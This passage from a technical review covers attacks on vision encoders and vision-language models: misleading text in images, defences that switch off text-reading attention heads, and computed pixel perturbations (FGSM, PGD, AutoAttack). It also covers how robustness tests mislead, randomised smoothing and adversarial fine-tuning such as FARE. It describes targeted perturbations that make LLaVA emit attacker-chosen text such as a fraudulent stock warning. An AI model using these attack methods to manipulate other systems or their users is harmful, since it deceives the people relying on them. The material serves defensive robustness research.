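### Twenty-two models on three tasks

Jia and colleagues also tested their 22 models with misleading text, on the same three tasks. The models were the six "robust" CLIP models, trained to resist adversarial perturbations, plus four ordinary CLIP models, four SigLIP 2 encoders, four PaliGemma 2 models and four BLIP-2 models, which join a frozen encoder to a language model. For classification, they used RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with misleading handwritten or printed labels, and ImageNet pictures overlaid with wrong class names. For segmentation and question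 answering, they added confusing text to standard images.

Ordinary CLIP lost accuracy on all three tasks, though less from misleading text than from the generated animal pictures. SigLIP 2 was the most robust overall, as it was on ImageNet-A. Added text hardly affected BLIP-2 in segmentation, but its outlines were poor even without it, especially on ImageNet-A. In question answering, the BLIP-2 models that used Google's Flan-T5 as their language model were less affected by misleading text than those that used Meta's OPT, which fits the SCAM results.

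The robust CLIP models did worse than ordinary CLIP here too, averaging 31.6 per cent on RTA-100. Training against changes too small to see does not expose a model to large, legible words. Part of the gap may also come from lower general accuracy. Jia and colleagues describe the robust models' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet as comparable, but write elsewhere that such models often lose performance on standard tests. RTA-100 cannot be used to check this because, unlike SCAM, it has no clean copies of its photographs.

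Jia and colleagues blame CLIP's errors on its reliance on local text. Their heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, shift from the object to the written word. In robust CLIP the maps are smoother but still respond to text. SigLIP 2 and BLIP-2 relied on text mainly when the object was unclear.

They also switched off CLIP's attention heads, the parallel sets of attention weights in each layer, one at a time. A few heads responded strongly to text in typographic images, but no consistent pattern appeared on ImageNet-A or the generated animals. Removing selected heads may therefore help against misleading words but is unlikely to help with difficult photographs in general.

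### Switching off the heads that read

An encoder usually processes the image without the question, so a later part of the system has to determine whether the words matter. A defence that removes the encoder's ability to read text therefore suits only systems that never need that ability.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) built such a defence for CLIP in *Dyslexify*. They first trained simple classifiers on the class token at every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99 per cent of the time.

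They then placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each head, how much of the class token's attention to the image fell on the text. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they blocked each head's contribution to the class token and kept the change if accuracy on attacked images rose. They stopped when the next change would have lowered accuracy on clean images by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row brought no improvement. In total, they blocked 4.5 to 10.1 per cent of the heads, depending on the model.

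Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found the heads faster. They drew random directions in the space of each head's output and measured whether text patches contributed more to them than the rest of the picture did. This took less than a minute per model on one graphics processor.

Defense-Prefix, from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a learned vector before each class name. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for five CLIP models of different sizes. The first three attack sets contain photographs of real notes, and the fourth contains images with words added in an image editor. The clean score without a defence comes from Hufe and colleagues, and the rest come from Liu and colleagues.

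| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 |
| Random directions | 81.0 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 |

All three defences recovered much of the lost accuracy with almost no loss on clean images. The comparison exaggerates the newest method's lead, because Liu and colleagues gave Dyslexify only 0.1 per cent of ImageNet's training images to find its attention heads. With the original, larger set, Dyslexify scored 68.5, 70.7 and 72.2 on the three sets of real notes. PAINT has only 110 photographs, so small differences on it are weak evidence. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports improvements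 of up to 46.9 per cent, with a loss of up to 1 per cent on clean images.

Hufe and colleagues found that a much simpler defence, blurring any text that a detector finds in the image, did better than Dyslexify. On attacked ImageNet-100 pictures, their largest model scored 61.9 per cent undefended, 78.6 with Dyslexify and 80.8 with blurring. Blurring also did better at the other four model sizes, and it changed accuracy on clean images by less than 0.3 points. However, blurring adds a step for every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once.

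None of these tests measures how well the defences work against an attacker who adapts to them. Such an attacker can try many words, sizes and positions and keep whichever works, although Hufe and colleagues consider a test of this kind infeasible because attackers cannot compute gradients through the choice of a word. The scores in the table are averages over fixed pictures, so they may overstate the protection.

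The defended models are much worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues tested them on cropped pictures of single words, with a short list of possible answers for each. The defence lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent and the largest model's from 74.8 to 54.5. They recommend these models only where misleading text is a greater danger than poor reading, as with a CLIP model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, added text lowered that model's accuracy from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent, and Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4.

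Switching off heads has achieved much less inside VLMs. Liu and colleagues tested seven VLMs on questions where the model had to ignore misleading text. Accuracy rose from 70.1 to 71.7 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 48.2 to 49.8 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, and did not improve for InternVL3.5-14B. Liu and colleagues call the gains substantial, but the largest average gain was 1.7 points. Most VLMs use patch tokens, which carry the text by many routes, and they removed only some heads in the last fifth of the encoder's layers.

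*QuISE* instead edits the image according to the question, removing the influence of text that is irrelevant to the answer. For the labelled apple, the word "iPod" is irrelevant to "What fruit is this?" but is the answer to "What is written on the label?" If the defence misjudges relevance, it will either leave the attack in place or remove the answer.

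## How resistance to computed perturbations is measured

An attacker who has the encoder's weights can calculate which changes to an image's pixel values do the most harm, and those changes can be too small for a person to notice. Misleading words in an image, by contrast, have to be legible, and an attacker finds the ones that work by trying them. Researchers measure a model's resistance to computed changes by carrying out such attacks and counting the images that the model still handles correctly, so a weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust.

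### The threat model

A robustness score means something only together with the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. Researchers call this set of assumptions the threat model.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the answer the attacker chose, which for a VLM can be a whole sentence. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, computed changes to ordinary photographs that made the VLM LLaVA reply "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing". They warn that someone could spread such images online to defraud people who ask a model about them.

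A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but can query the model, or compute the perturbation on another model and hope it also works on the target. Papers don't always use these terms in the same way. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses "black-box" for an attacker who has the weights and gradients but doesn't know how the user will preprocess the image.

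The budget, epsilon (ε), usually limits how much each colour value can change. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and models rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value move up to four levels either way. Schlarmann and colleagues describe changes of 2/255 as imperceptible and say a user paying close attention could notice 4/255. A budget of 4/255 is standard for ImageNet. Tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel images, usually allow 8/255, as *Auto-ART* (2026) notes. Other tests limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) or the number of pixels the attacker may alter.

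The attacker normally computes a new perturbation for every image. An attacker who can't see the images in advance can use a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images.

### Why tiny changes are enough

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each value by a weight and adding up the results, and that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. The attacker can raise each value that has a negative weight by 4/255 and lower each value that has a positive weight by the same amount. Every change then lowers the score, and the total is:

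150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 = 2.36

If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical total grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388, so the score would move by only about 0.006:

388 × 0.001 × 4/255 = 0.006

If the correct class scores 1 higher than the only other class, the softmax gives it a probability of 0.73. Random changes barely affect this probability. The aligned changes make the correct class score 1.36 lower than the other, and its probability falls to 0.20. The two altered pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every point.

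This is why a model can cope with the random noise in ImageNet-C but fail against a much fainter computed change. In this example, the aligned change is 388 times as effective as a random one, whatever the size of the weights. At 448 by 448 pixels, the input size of the largest PE model, the ratio would be 776. Larger images don't necessarily make an encoder easier to attack, because training may also give each value a smaller weight.

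For very small changes to an image, a vision encoder often behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the image's colour values. The weights are the entries of the gradient, which measure how much the output changes when each colour value rises slightly.

### Projected gradient descent

The attacker's problem is to find the change δ that raises the model's loss as far as possible within the budget:

maximise L( f(x + δ), y ) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value *i*

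Here *x* is the image, *y* is the correct answer and *L* is a loss that rises as the model's output moves away from *y*. The altered image must also be valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

The simplest solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction. The model's response bends, however, so the best direction at the original picture may not be the best one a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

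δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε )

The step size is α. The clip operation moves any value past the limit back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name.

*Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) uses a version of PGD that needs only the vision encoder, with no correct answer or question. The loss is the mean squared difference between the embeddings of the altered and original pictures. The attack starts from a random change within the budget. This is necessary because at the original picture both the difference and its gradient are zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. The mildest setting has a budget of 1/255, steps of 0.2/255 and 100 iterations. Five steps in one direction would use up the budget, so the attack has plenty of iterations left to reverse unhelpful changes.

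### Robust accuracy and the standard tests

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly after an attacker alters each one within the budget. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularised the measure, using PGD with a fixed number of steps.

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true figure. If a model labels 600 of 1,000 images correctly after a PGD attack, the attack has found harmful changes for the other 400 but may have missed some for the 600. If another attack breaks 50 of those 600, measured robust accuracy falls from 60 to 55 per cent, and the true figure may be lower still.

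Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein developed AutoAttack in 2020 to make the estimates more reliable. It combines four attacks and has no settings for the tester to choose, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes:

- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, halving it and returning to the best change so far when progress stalls.
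- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss called the difference of logits ratio. This divides the right class's lead by the spread among the top scores.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which searches for the smallest change that gives a wrong label.
- Square Attack, which alters square regions at random and keeps any change that helps. It uses the model's scores but no gradients.

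The ratio avoids a rounding problem in the cross-entropy loss. If the correct class's exponent in the softmax is 20 higher than the runner-up's, the runner-up's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The smallest positive number that 16-bit arithmetic can represent is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the probability rounds to zero and the gradient of the loss disappears. Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so a model can't appear robust just because its scores are large.

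Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and found that their published robust accuracy was often more than 10 percentage points too high. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now uses AutoAttack to compare models under fixed limits on perturbation size. The leaderboard generally leaves out defences that process images randomly or give no useful gradients, because a fixed set of attacks is unreliable against them.

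Evaluators have to combine the results of several attacks image by image. If one attack fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, averaging the results gives 50 per cent accuracy, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on every image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) therefore counts an image as correct only if the model labels it correctly both unaltered and after each of four attacks.

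### How a test can overstate robustness

A common fault in these tests is using too few attack steps. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, ran many attacks on encoders trained without labels, including a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. After a single FGSM step, the MAE still labelled 41.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 14.2 per cent for a DINOv2 model. After 40 steps of PGD with the same budget, the figures were 1.9 and 0.7 per cent. The one-step test suggests that the MAE is about three times as robust, but neither model has any useful resistance to the longer attack.

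Some defences hide the gradient without removing the weakness. If a program rounds every colour value to one of eight levels before passing the picture to an encoder, a tiny change to a value usually doesn't alter its rounded level. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD can't use it to find harmful changes. Those changes still exist, and an attacker can find them by computing the gradient as though the rounding were absent. *Dithering Defense* (2026) proposes a related method for DINOv2 and PaliGemma, a VLM with a frozen SigLIP encoder. Dithering reduces the number of colour levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. A fair test of any such method has to include an attacker who works around the rounding.

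An attack that takes the defence into account in this way is called an adaptive attack. Defences that use randomness also need to be tested with adaptive attacks. *PDA* (2026) presents a defence for VLMs that paraphrases the question at random and breaks it into parts. Ordinary PGD computes its gradient from only one random version, so the perturbation may fail on the version the model uses later. *PDA* therefore adds attacks aimed at the random steps. Such attacks usually average the loss over many random versions to find a perturbation that works on most of them.

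Averaging over many noisy copies may not be enough to test a defence that relies on random noise. Malik and colleagues added random noise to images before passing them to LLaVA, which raised its scores under attack from near zero to about those of models built to resist attack. The gain survived an attacker who averaged in this way, but they say it does not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker. They therefore present the noise as a practical defence for cases where the attacker doesn't know exactly what noise the user will add.

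One way to expose a weak attack is to increase its perturbation budget. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so it should never raise accuracy. When Malik and colleagues ran a single Auto-PGD attack on LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, LLaVA scored 6.2 on TextVQA at 4/255 and 6.5 at 8/255. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the attack did not always find the worst change at 8/255.

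The paper by Çağatan and colleagues has similar signs. A small vision transformer trained with DINO had an accuracy of 0.00 per cent after 20 steps of PGD and 3.84 per cent after 40. For a model trained with SimCLR, an early contrastive method, accuracy was 24.3 per cent after one FGSM step at the smaller budget and 26.6 per cent after 20 steps of PGD. Extra steps shouldn't help the model, so the PGD settings were probably poor, and a better-tuned attack would probably have lowered some of the scores.

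### Attacking captions and answers

A VLM writes text, so there is no fixed list of classes from which to compute a loss. Attackers use the loss from ordinary training instead, added up over the words of a reference answer:

L = − Σₜ log P( yₜ | earlier words, image, question )

Testers look for the change to the image that makes the model least likely to give the reference answer. After the attack, they report accuracy for questions and, for captions, the CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote.

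One reference answer is not enough. An attack that makes "a dog on a beach" unlikely may leave the model writing "a puppy by the sea", which is just as good. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore attack each image repeatedly:

1. For captioning, they run 100 steps of Auto-PGD against each of the five human captions in turn. To save time they use half precision, which is arithmetic with 16-bit numbers.
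2. After each run they score the model's new caption. They stop attacking an image once its score falls below 10 on COCO or 2 on Flickr30k, less than a tenth of LLaVA's usual score.
3. They attack the remaining images again in single precision (32-bit numbers), which is slower but gives more accurate gradients. This run starts from the most damaging change so far and uses the caption that produced it.

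For questions, the attacks use the five most common of the ten human answers and stop only when the score reaches zero. Separate targeted attacks push the model to answer "Maybe" or "Word", which are wrong for most questions.

Schlarmann and colleagues compared this procedure with an earlier one that ran a single attack in single precision. They tested both on a VLM called OpenFlamingo, using 200 images from each of two tests. The new procedure was stronger and took 40 minutes on average instead of five hours. At a budget of 2/255, it lowered the captioning score of the model with the ordinary CLIP encoder to 1.3, compared with 5.7 under the earlier attack. With an encoder trained to resist attack, the score under the new procedure was less than half the score under the earlier one.

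Malik and colleagues ran both kinds of test on LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, using 500 images from each collection and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The single attack used one reference answer and 100 steps in half precision.

| Test | No attack | Single attack | Repeated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 121.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 79.4 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
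| OK-VQA | 56.3 | 8.1 | 0 |
| TextVQA | 42.9 | 6.5 | 0 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 75.5 | 26.3 | 0 |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind people) | 43.6 | 8.9 | 0 |

The single attack cut the model's accuracy on VQAv2 to a third of its original value, and the repeated attacks cut it to zero. Some accuracy probably survived the single attack partly because VQAv2 gives credit for any answer that enough of the ten annotators gave. An attack that moves the model away from the most common answer can leave it on another one that still earns credit.

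The choice of attack can also change how effective a defence appears. An earlier study found that adding text to the prompt, such as a warning that the image might be manipulated, made ordinary VLMs more robust. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with the stronger attack and found only marginal gains.

Targeted attacks on a VLM need many more steps. Schlarmann and colleagues tried each of six target texts on 25 images, counting an attack as successful only if the model's output contained the target exactly. With a budget of 2/255 and 10,000 steps, all 150 attacks on LLaVA succeeded. With 500 steps, 89 succeeded, and the success rate varied by target from 7 of 25 (a command to send an email) to 25 of 25 (an insult to the user). Stopping at 500 steps might therefore have made the model seem to resist about two in five attacks. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough for every attack.

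### Guarantees from random noise

Certified robustness is a guarantee against every change up to a certain size, including changes that no known attack would find. The usual method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues established in 2019.

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into a smoothed one. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each and runs the classifier on all of them. The noise at each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

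Let *p_A* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p_B* the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed answer can't change as long as the Euclidean length of the attacker's change is less than:

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ at 0.5, *p_A* at 0.9 and *p_B* at 0.1:

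R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

A change of 4/255 to every value of a 224-pixel image has a length of 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1. The guarantee covers changes up to length 0.64, about a tenth of that. A change of length 0.64 spread evenly over the image moves each value by only 0.4/255.

Çağatan and colleagues limited PGD to a length of 0.5, presumably on the same scale, and reduced the accuracy of eight ordinary ResNet-50 models to between 0.7 and 5.2 per cent. A classifier that kept its labels within a radius of 0.64 would withstand all of those attacks.

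Extending the guarantee to a radius of 6.1 is impractical. With σ at 0.5, *p_A* would have to be within about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ of 1, and no realistic number of samples can establish that. If 10,000 noisy copies all got the same label, a tester could say with 99.9 per cent confidence that *p_A* was at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6. Ten times as many copies would raise it to 1.9. The alternative is to add more noise. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a radius of 6.1 needs a σ of about 4.7, but colour values only run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would hide the image.

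Even a σ of 0.5 is heavy noise, and the underlying classifier has to recognise objects through it. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, which has to process thousands of noisy copies of each picture. It ensures that the label will stay the same, whether or not the label is right. Malik and colleagues' noise defence has no such guarantee, since it doesn't take a vote among noisy copies or bound the label probabilities.

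Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a large enough certified radius. It is a lower bound on the classifier's robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. For a budget of 4/255 on large images, the gap between the two can be so wide that neither is a good estimate of the true value.

### Ordinary encoders under attack

Schlarmann and colleagues tested OpenAI's large CLIP model on 1,000 images each from ImageNet and 13 other datasets. They ran the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, with 100 steps each. Without an attack, CLIP labelled 74.9 per cent of the ImageNet images correctly and averaged 73.1 per cent on the other datasets. Under attack at 2/255, both figures fell to 0.0. A smaller CLIP model fell from 62.2 to 0.0 per cent on ImageNet even at 1/255.

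The other sets include two of the distribution-shift tests from PE's report. CLIP scored 87.9 per cent on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings, cartoons and embroideries, and 59.6 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch. Under attack at 2/255, a change that people couldn't see, its scores fell to 0.0 and 0.1 per cent.

Çağatan and colleagues tested a wider range of training methods, using seven ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet without labels and one trained with labels. They ran 18 attacks that compute a new change for each image and 16 that use universal perturbations. The next table draws on the *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, which gives the result of every attack, and adds three vision transformers. Figures are accuracy in per cent. The budget for FGSM and PGD is printed as 1, without a unit. This presumably means 1/255,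 since a budget of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would let the attacker replace the whole picture.

| Model | No attack | FGSM, one step | PGD, 40 steps | Average of 18 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 76.1 | 12.2 | 0.3 | 31.4 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 15.5 | 0.8 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 75.3 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 27.3 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 68.9 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 26.6 |
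| Vision transformer, DINO | 78.0 | 22.2 | 8.4 | 42.6 |
| Vision transformer, DINOv2 | 84.4 | 14.2 | 0.7 | 40.5 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 41.6 | 1.9 | 41.8 |

On average across the 18 per-image attacks, the model trained with labels did better than three of the seven self-supervised models (DINO, SimCLR and SwAV). These results don't support the paper's conclusion that self-supervised models are consistently more robust.

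The averages are also a poor measure of security because they include attacks that hardly work. One of the 18 attacks changes a single pixel and left the model trained with labels at 73.3 per cent. A real attacker would use PGD, which left it at 0.3 per cent, so the average of the two scores doesn't reflect the threat. Under 40 steps of PGD, all eight ResNet-50 models scored between 0.1 and 1.2 per cent. The DINO transformer's 8.4 per cent is the only sign of a real difference, and that difference might disappear under a stronger attack.

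The largest version of DINOv2 did best in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, which used no computed perturbations, but the two smaller versions that Çağatan and colleagues attacked with PGD scored 0.3 and 0.7 per cent.

Testing an encoder's robustness on ImageNet helps predict its robustness on other datasets if its weights stay frozen. Çağatan and colleagues trained simple classifiers for other datasets on features from the ResNet-50 models. The models that lost the most accuracy under per-image attacks on ImageNet also tended to lose the most on those datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.79. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.12, so a developer who fine-tunes an encoder has to test it again.

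In segmentation, the training method made almost no difference. With frozen encoders, PGD cut the overlap scores from 74–78 to 10–14. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks exploit the segmentation network rather than the encoder. But the result would be the same if all the encoders were about equally fragile, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used untargeted PGD to attack two complete VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, on questions from VQAv2. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly at larger perturbation budgets. Fox and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't necessarily follow from performance on standard tests.

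A model can lose less accuracy under attack and still perform worse. One that falls from 50 to 25 per cent loses fewer percentage points than one that falls from 70 to 35, but it answers fewer questions correctly. The two VLMs also differ in their encoders, their language models and how they connect the two, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference in their results. Here too, PGD results are upper bounds on performance under attack. On the same kind of question, a single attack left LLaVA with a score of 26.3, while repeated attacks left it with zero.

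A search of preprints in October 2026 found no gradient-based test of PE, SigLIP 2 or DINOv3, though one may exist, particularly for the widely used SigLIP 2. The closest results are for the original SigLIP. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) compares six encoders under targeted attacks, and SigLIP behaved like encoders with no adversarial training at every budget. PE was trained with the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP, and none of the eight changes in its recipe involved computed perturbations. It would probably also fall to nearly zero at 2/255, but this is an inference from similar encoders.

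## Training encoders to resist perturbations

The most widely used defence against computed perturbations is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it to answer correctly anyway. The earliest versions for CLIP briefly trained a finished encoder this way. More recently, some teams have attacked the encoder throughout its training on web images and captions. These encoders withstand attacks much better inside a vision-language model than the earlier ones.

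### A minimisation over a maximisation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each image within the budget:

minimise over θ: the average over all pairs (x, y) of max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ), taken over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that most increases the loss. The training program solves it approximately with a few steps of PGD. For the outer minimisation, the program updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Each update changes which perturbations do the most harm, so the program must compute new ones for every batch.

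A simple example shows how this changes what a network learns. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs by a weighted sum of colour values. In pictures of cats, 10,000 of the values are 1/255 higher on average (the faint clue), and another 100 are 100/255 higher (the strong clue). If every value has the same weight *w*, each clue raises a cat's score by 10,000 × *w*/255.

With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can subtract 40,000 × *w*/255 through the faint clue, four times what it contributed, but only 400 × *w*/255 through the strong clue, 4 per cent of its contribution. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weights on the faint clue towards zero. If that clue also helped with unaltered pictures, the model becomes less accurate on them, which is the main reason to expect robustness to reduce clean accuracy.

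Adversarial training also takes more computation, because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times the usual amount. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times more computation. CLIP's ordinary training already takes a lot of computation, so fine-tuning a finished encoder was the obvious place to start.

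### Two ways to fine-tune CLIP

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues published the first such method, TeCoA, in 2022. It attacks ImageNet photographs and trains CLIP's vision encoder to match each one to the right class name. If *sₖ* is the cosine similarity between the perturbed image's embedding and the text embedding of class *k*, the loss for an image of class *y* is:

L(TeCoA) = max over δ of −log [ exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) ]

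The texts compete as they do in CLIP's own training, but they are 1,000 class names instead of the captions in a batch. The formula leaves out the temperature. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of these defences, credits TeCoA with observing that standard adversarial training destroys the link between images and text that zero-shot classification depends on.

Schlarmann and colleagues found two faults in TeCoA. Its loss uses only ImageNet's class names, so training can distort the embeddings of things that ImageNet doesn't name. The loss also compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores their length. Training could therefore double the length of some image embeddings without changing the loss, and a linear projector would then produce vectors twice as long as those the language model was trained on.

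Their own method, FARE, uses no text or labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, *φ₀*, and trains the new encoder, *φ*, so that its embedding of the perturbed image stays near the original's embedding of the clean one:

L(FARE) = max over δ of ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x) ‖²

The maximum covers the unaltered picture (δ = 0), so a small loss forces *φ(x)* to be close to *φ₀(x)*. On clean pictures, the projector and the language model therefore receive almost the same numbers they were trained on, and a developer can swap a FARE encoder into an existing VLM without retraining either one.

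Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that a small change in the embedding can only slightly change its similarity to any text *t*, whose embedding is *ψ(t)*:

| cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t)) | ≤ min( 2/‖φ₀(x)‖, 2/‖φ(x)‖ ) · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖

If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies 0.5 away, the similarity changes by at most 0.1. In the labelled apple example, though, the similarities for "apple" and "iPod" differed by only 0.05. The bound guarantees that the label stays the same only if the embedding moves much less than 0.5.

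The fine-tuning takes about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train CLIP. Its two passes through ImageNet process about 2.6 million images, or 0.02 per cent of the 12.8 billion used in CLIP's training, and the ten PGD steps for each image increase the computation about ten times.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on OpenAI's large CLIP model. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent, and the budget after each method's name is the one its developers used in training.

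| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | ImageNet-A, attacked | ImageNet-R, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 75.5 | 70.8 | 87.8 | – | – | – |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 76.6 | 77.5 | 89.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1 | 32.5 | 80.1 | 35.7 | 2.1 | 36.7 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5 | 40.6 | 85.5 | 17.4 | 1.2 | 25.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9 | 19.8 | 74.4 | 42.5 | 3.0 | 41.9 |
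| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8 | 23.7 | 80.2 | 35.4 | 2.6 | 40.7 |

All four tuned encoders resist attacks on ImageNet far better than CLIP does, but they are much worse at recognising the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. TeCoA with the smaller budget made CLIP more accurate on ImageNet, whose labels it had trained on, but less than half as accurate on ImageNet-A. FARE kept more of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Neither method made much difference when an attacker altered ImageNet-A photographs, and no tuned encoder scored above 3 per cent on the altered photographs.

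In LLaVA, FARE's advantage was clearer. Schlarmann and colleagues put encoders tuned at 2/255 into the model without further training and averaged its scores on two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. With the original CLIP, the average was 76.2 on clean images and 2.3 under attack at 2/255. It was 61.6 and 28.3 with TeCoA, and 71.1 and 33.2 with FARE. Encoders tuned at 4/255 did worse on clean images, but only they fully resisted attempts to make the model write text chosen by the attacker.

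### Comparing directions instead of distances

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity. Let *p* be the embedding of the perturbed image and *c* the embedding of the clean one. Their loss is:

L(Sim-CLIP) = −½ [ cos(p, stop(c)) + cos(c, stop(p)) ]

The "stop" operation treats a vector as a constant, so each half of the loss adjusts only one of the two embeddings. Without this or a similar technique, the encoder could reach the lowest possible loss by giving every image the same vector, a failure called collapse.

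Hossain and Imteaj argue that squared distance works badly in spaces with many dimensions, where most points are about equally far apart. The argument is weak, because for vectors of length 1 the two measures are equivalent:

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

The main difference is that cosine similarity ignores length, one of the faults Schlarmann and colleagues had found in TeCoA. In Sim-CLIP's loss as printed, both embeddings also come from the encoder being trained. The loss does not use a frozen copy of CLIP, so only the short training keeps the new encoder close to the original.

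Hossain and Imteaj reported better results for Sim-CLIP than for FARE. Using LLaVA with encoders tuned at 4/255, they measured COCO caption scores of 44.3 for Sim-CLIP and 41.6 for FARE under attack at 8/255. Malik and colleagues later retrained both encoders for 336-pixel images and found the reverse, with scores of 38.1 for Sim-CLIP and 48.6 for FARE. Under repeated attacks, the scores were 15.0 for Sim-CLIP and 17.9 for FARE. Sim-CLIP did better on some individual tests, such as OK-VQA, but the retest doesn't support a general advantage.

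### Bringing the text back

FARE avoids overfitting to class names by using no text, yet most attacks on CLIP aim to separate an image from a text. Several later methods therefore combine text with an anchor to the original model. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, had a VLM describe every ImageNet photograph in about 50 words. Their method, QT-AFT, adds CLIP's contrastive loss on these captions to FARE's loss:

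L(QT-AFT) = ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x) ‖² + 10 · L(contrastive)

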